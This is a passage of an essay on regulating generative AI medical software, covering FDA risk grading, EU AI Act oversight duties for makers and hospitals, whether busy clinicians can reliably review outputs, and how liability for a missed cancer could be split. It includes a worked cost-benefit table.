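Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes a grid that rates software's risk by how independently it acts, from providing information to acting alone, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The higher the software rates on both, the more evidence its maker would need. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower the software's rating. Software for patients might get a higher rating because patients can't check what it tells them.

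The testing would resemble how doctors qualify. Makers would run the finished product through many test cases, including some that check whether it recognises danger signs and avoids false reassurance. They would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, first on past records and, for the riskiest products, in a prospective study. Test cases with back pain, anaemia and high calcium could have exposed the fault in the back-pain software before it reached a patient.

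The FDA also raises the possibility of comparing a device with a reference clinician. DHInsights quotes a passage in which the agency considers testing the clinician and the device as a team, or the device alone if it will work alone. Testing the team would be an advance because it would measure whether review improves the result, and the exemption for decision-support software is based on the assumption that it does.

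Another proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of the software, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The first point is right, since generative AI products change often. But Innolitics' clients would save money from this change, and monitoring can miss rare errors for a long time.

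Software like this might fall outside the new approach, because the paper concerns devices and the FDA has just said it will not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid but asks the agency not to use the word "device" for functions outside the legal definition.

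### What doctors and hospitals asked for

The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026: *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026: *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

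The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) was among the groups that sent recommendations. In an earlier submission, from December 2025, the AHA had asked for standards requiring vendors and developers to measure how their devices perform after hospitals start using them. It also asked the FDA to address infrastructure barriers to doing so.

The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk. In June, it had adopted policies stating that AI should assist physicians rather than make decisions by itself, and that physician oversight is essential wherever AI is used in patient care.

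Doctors can consistently ask for the final say and for makers to take responsibility, if the authority to overrule software doesn't make a doctor responsible for all its errors. The providers' argument is strongest for faults in design. The maker of the back-pain software could have discovered that it neglected blood results, and no individual doctor could have. The argument is weaker for faults in use, because the maker didn't decide how long the visit would last.

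### Duties of makers and hospitals in the European Union

EU law has no matching exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that recommends treatment is generally a medical device that an independent body must assess, and the EU's AI Act classifies AI in such devices as high-risk.

Article 14 of the act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. The maker either builds the necessary measures into the system or tells the hospital what to put in place.

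Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk to patients, it must inform the maker and suspend use.

In the back-pain case, the maker might comply with Article 14 by showing the blood results beside the recommendation and marking the ones the software used. Under Article 26, the hospital would have to train the doctor in the software's known weaknesses and let the doctor overrule it. These duties go further than the American test because they apply to the hospital as well as the product.

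Both articles still leave gaps. Knowing about automation bias protects only weakly against it, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training followed planted errors in the ChatGPT trial. Neither article gives the reviewer a right to enough time for the review, although a court or regulator could decide that "necessary support" includes it.

A 2026 amendment gave hospitals and manufacturers another year to prepare by delaying the EU duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Until then, a hospital can write similar terms into its contracts with suppliers.

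### Whether a busy clinician can be the safeguard

Both legal systems rely on a capable reviewer to catch enough errors. Toro-Tobon notes that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. The idea comes from engineering and appeals to regulators because it offers safety without delaying new tools. In his view, it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

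In a *Lancet* viewpoint quoted by Pakenham-Walsh, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce clinician review to "cursory approvals". They add that a single reviewer is badly placed to notice harm to a particular group. If the back-pain software missed more cancers in patients of one ethnic group, a doctor who saw one such case in ten years couldn't know. They propose that communities should be able to suspend harmful systems, but this would address the problem only if somebody also collected figures for each group.

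The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require human involvement without specifying the human's role. A person might be there to correct errors, slow a process down, treat people with dignity or take the blame, and these roles need different arrangements. The doctor in the back-pain case had little chance to correct the error but could still take the blame for it.

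The best reply to these critics is that the review they describe is badly designed. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, whose commentary Duke Health summarises, agree with them that involving a clinician is not enough. The table applies their four conditions, introduced at the start, to the back-pain case.

| Condition | What the doctor needed | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | To know that the software gave blood results little weight | The maker, by testing and disclosing it; the hospital, by training staff |
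| Time to assess the output | A few minutes to open the results and think | The hospital, through its schedule |
| Authority to challenge it | Freedom to order tests without having to justify each override | The hospital |
| Practical ability to intervene | A simple way to reject the recommendation and order the tests | The maker and the hospital |

The doctor controls almost none of these conditions, so van de Sande and colleagues want organisations to plan for them when buying a tool and maintain them until they retire the tool, instead of relying on individuals to be vigilant.

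Some hospitals have met conditions like these. Duke made reviewing sepsis alerts part of the job of nurses who could phone the emergency physician. But a review of 12 deployments found no formal continuing oversight, so such arrangements may be unusual. The sample is small, and the hospitals may have had informal checks that nobody recorded. Still, hospitals that rely on informal checks have little way of knowing when they stop working.

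Neither the critics nor van de Sande's team thinks a doctor's signature shows that anyone reviewed the output properly. They disagree about whether better conditions can make case-by-case review dependable, and the answer probably depends on the tool. With enough time, a doctor can check a recommendation about back pain against a few blood results, but more time would help much less with an unexplained image score.

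### Who might pay for the missed diagnosis

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. The man's lawyers would argue that a reasonable doctor would have investigated back pain with anaemia and high calcium, and the software's recommendation would probably be a poor defence.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the cases in which a doctor follows or rejects an AI recommendation. They concluded that under American law, doctors mainly risk liability when they depart from the usual standard of care and the patient is harmed. This gives doctors a reason to check the AI's advice, but it also encourages them to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. They may reject unusual advice even if it is right.

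Liability can also lead doctors to accept too much, as in the thyroid example at the start. With the back-pain software, a worried doctor's safest course might be to refer every patient it flags and many it doesn't. That would find a few more cancers but cause many needless scans.

Hospitals, like other employers, are usually liable for their employees' negligence. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by introducing software without testing it or by leaving staff no time to use it safely. One advantage of holding the hospital liable is that it controls the schedule and can look for patterns across thousands of visits. But it may try to protect itself with paperwork, by making doctors tick a box to confirm that they reviewed each recommendation.

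In the United States, courts often accept that a device maker has met its duty to warn patients if it warned their doctor. The exemption for decision-support software could strengthen that defence. Because the maker sold the software on the basis that a professional could independently review each recommendation, it can argue that the doctor should have done so. If a court agreed, the assumption of independent review would have spared the maker liability for the injury as well as regulation before the sale.

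EU law is moving in the other direction. A revised directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A maker that pays for missed diagnoses has a strong reason to improve its software, but also a reason to lower the threshold for warnings, because hospitals would bear the cost of false alarms.

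### How the split affects the incentive to check

In purely financial terms, a party has a reason to take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < injuries avoided × damages for each injury × share of damages that the party pays

Suppose clinics use the back-pain software in 500,000 visits a year, and it contributes to a missed cancer in one visit in 10,000, or 50 a year. Each missed cancer leads to $1 million in damages. One hospital has 20,000 of the visits and two of the missed cancers. The hospital could catch half of its errors by adding two minutes of checking to each visit. The maker could prevent 80% of all the errors by redesigning the software.

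| | Hospital adds two minutes per visit | Maker redesigns the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the first year | $140,000 | $2 million |
| Missed cancers avoided | 1 | 40 |
| Damages avoided | $1 million | $40 million |
| Share of damages that makes it worthwhile | 14% | 5% |

Splitting the damages equally would give the maker a financial reason to redesign its product and the hospital one to provide the two minutes. If either paid everything, the other would have no such reason. Making the doctor pay would achieve neither change, because the doctor can't redesign the software or lengthen the visits.

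Checking is worth less as the software improves. After the redesign, the hospital would have 0.4 missed cancers a year, and checking would prevent 0.2 of them, worth $200,000. The hospital would then recover the $140,000 cost of the extra time only if it bore at least 70% of the damages. If the redesign had prevented 90% of the errors, checking would save just $100,000, and the hospital could protect patients better by spending the $140,000 on something else. A rule that requires the same review of every output forever would prevent the hospital from redirecting that money.

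In practice, liability creates weaker and less predictable incentives, because many injured patients never sue, insurance spreads the cost, and nobody knows in advance how a court will divide the blame. Doctors also check for reasons unrelated to money. A contract can settle in advance how the hospital and the maker divide liability. The maker of the eye-screening system LumineticsCore accepts liability this way.

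However responsibility is split, a court needs to know what the software received and what it displayed. Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The man with back pain learned that he had cancer after eight months. By then, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the one record that could show whether the software ignored his blood results or never received them.
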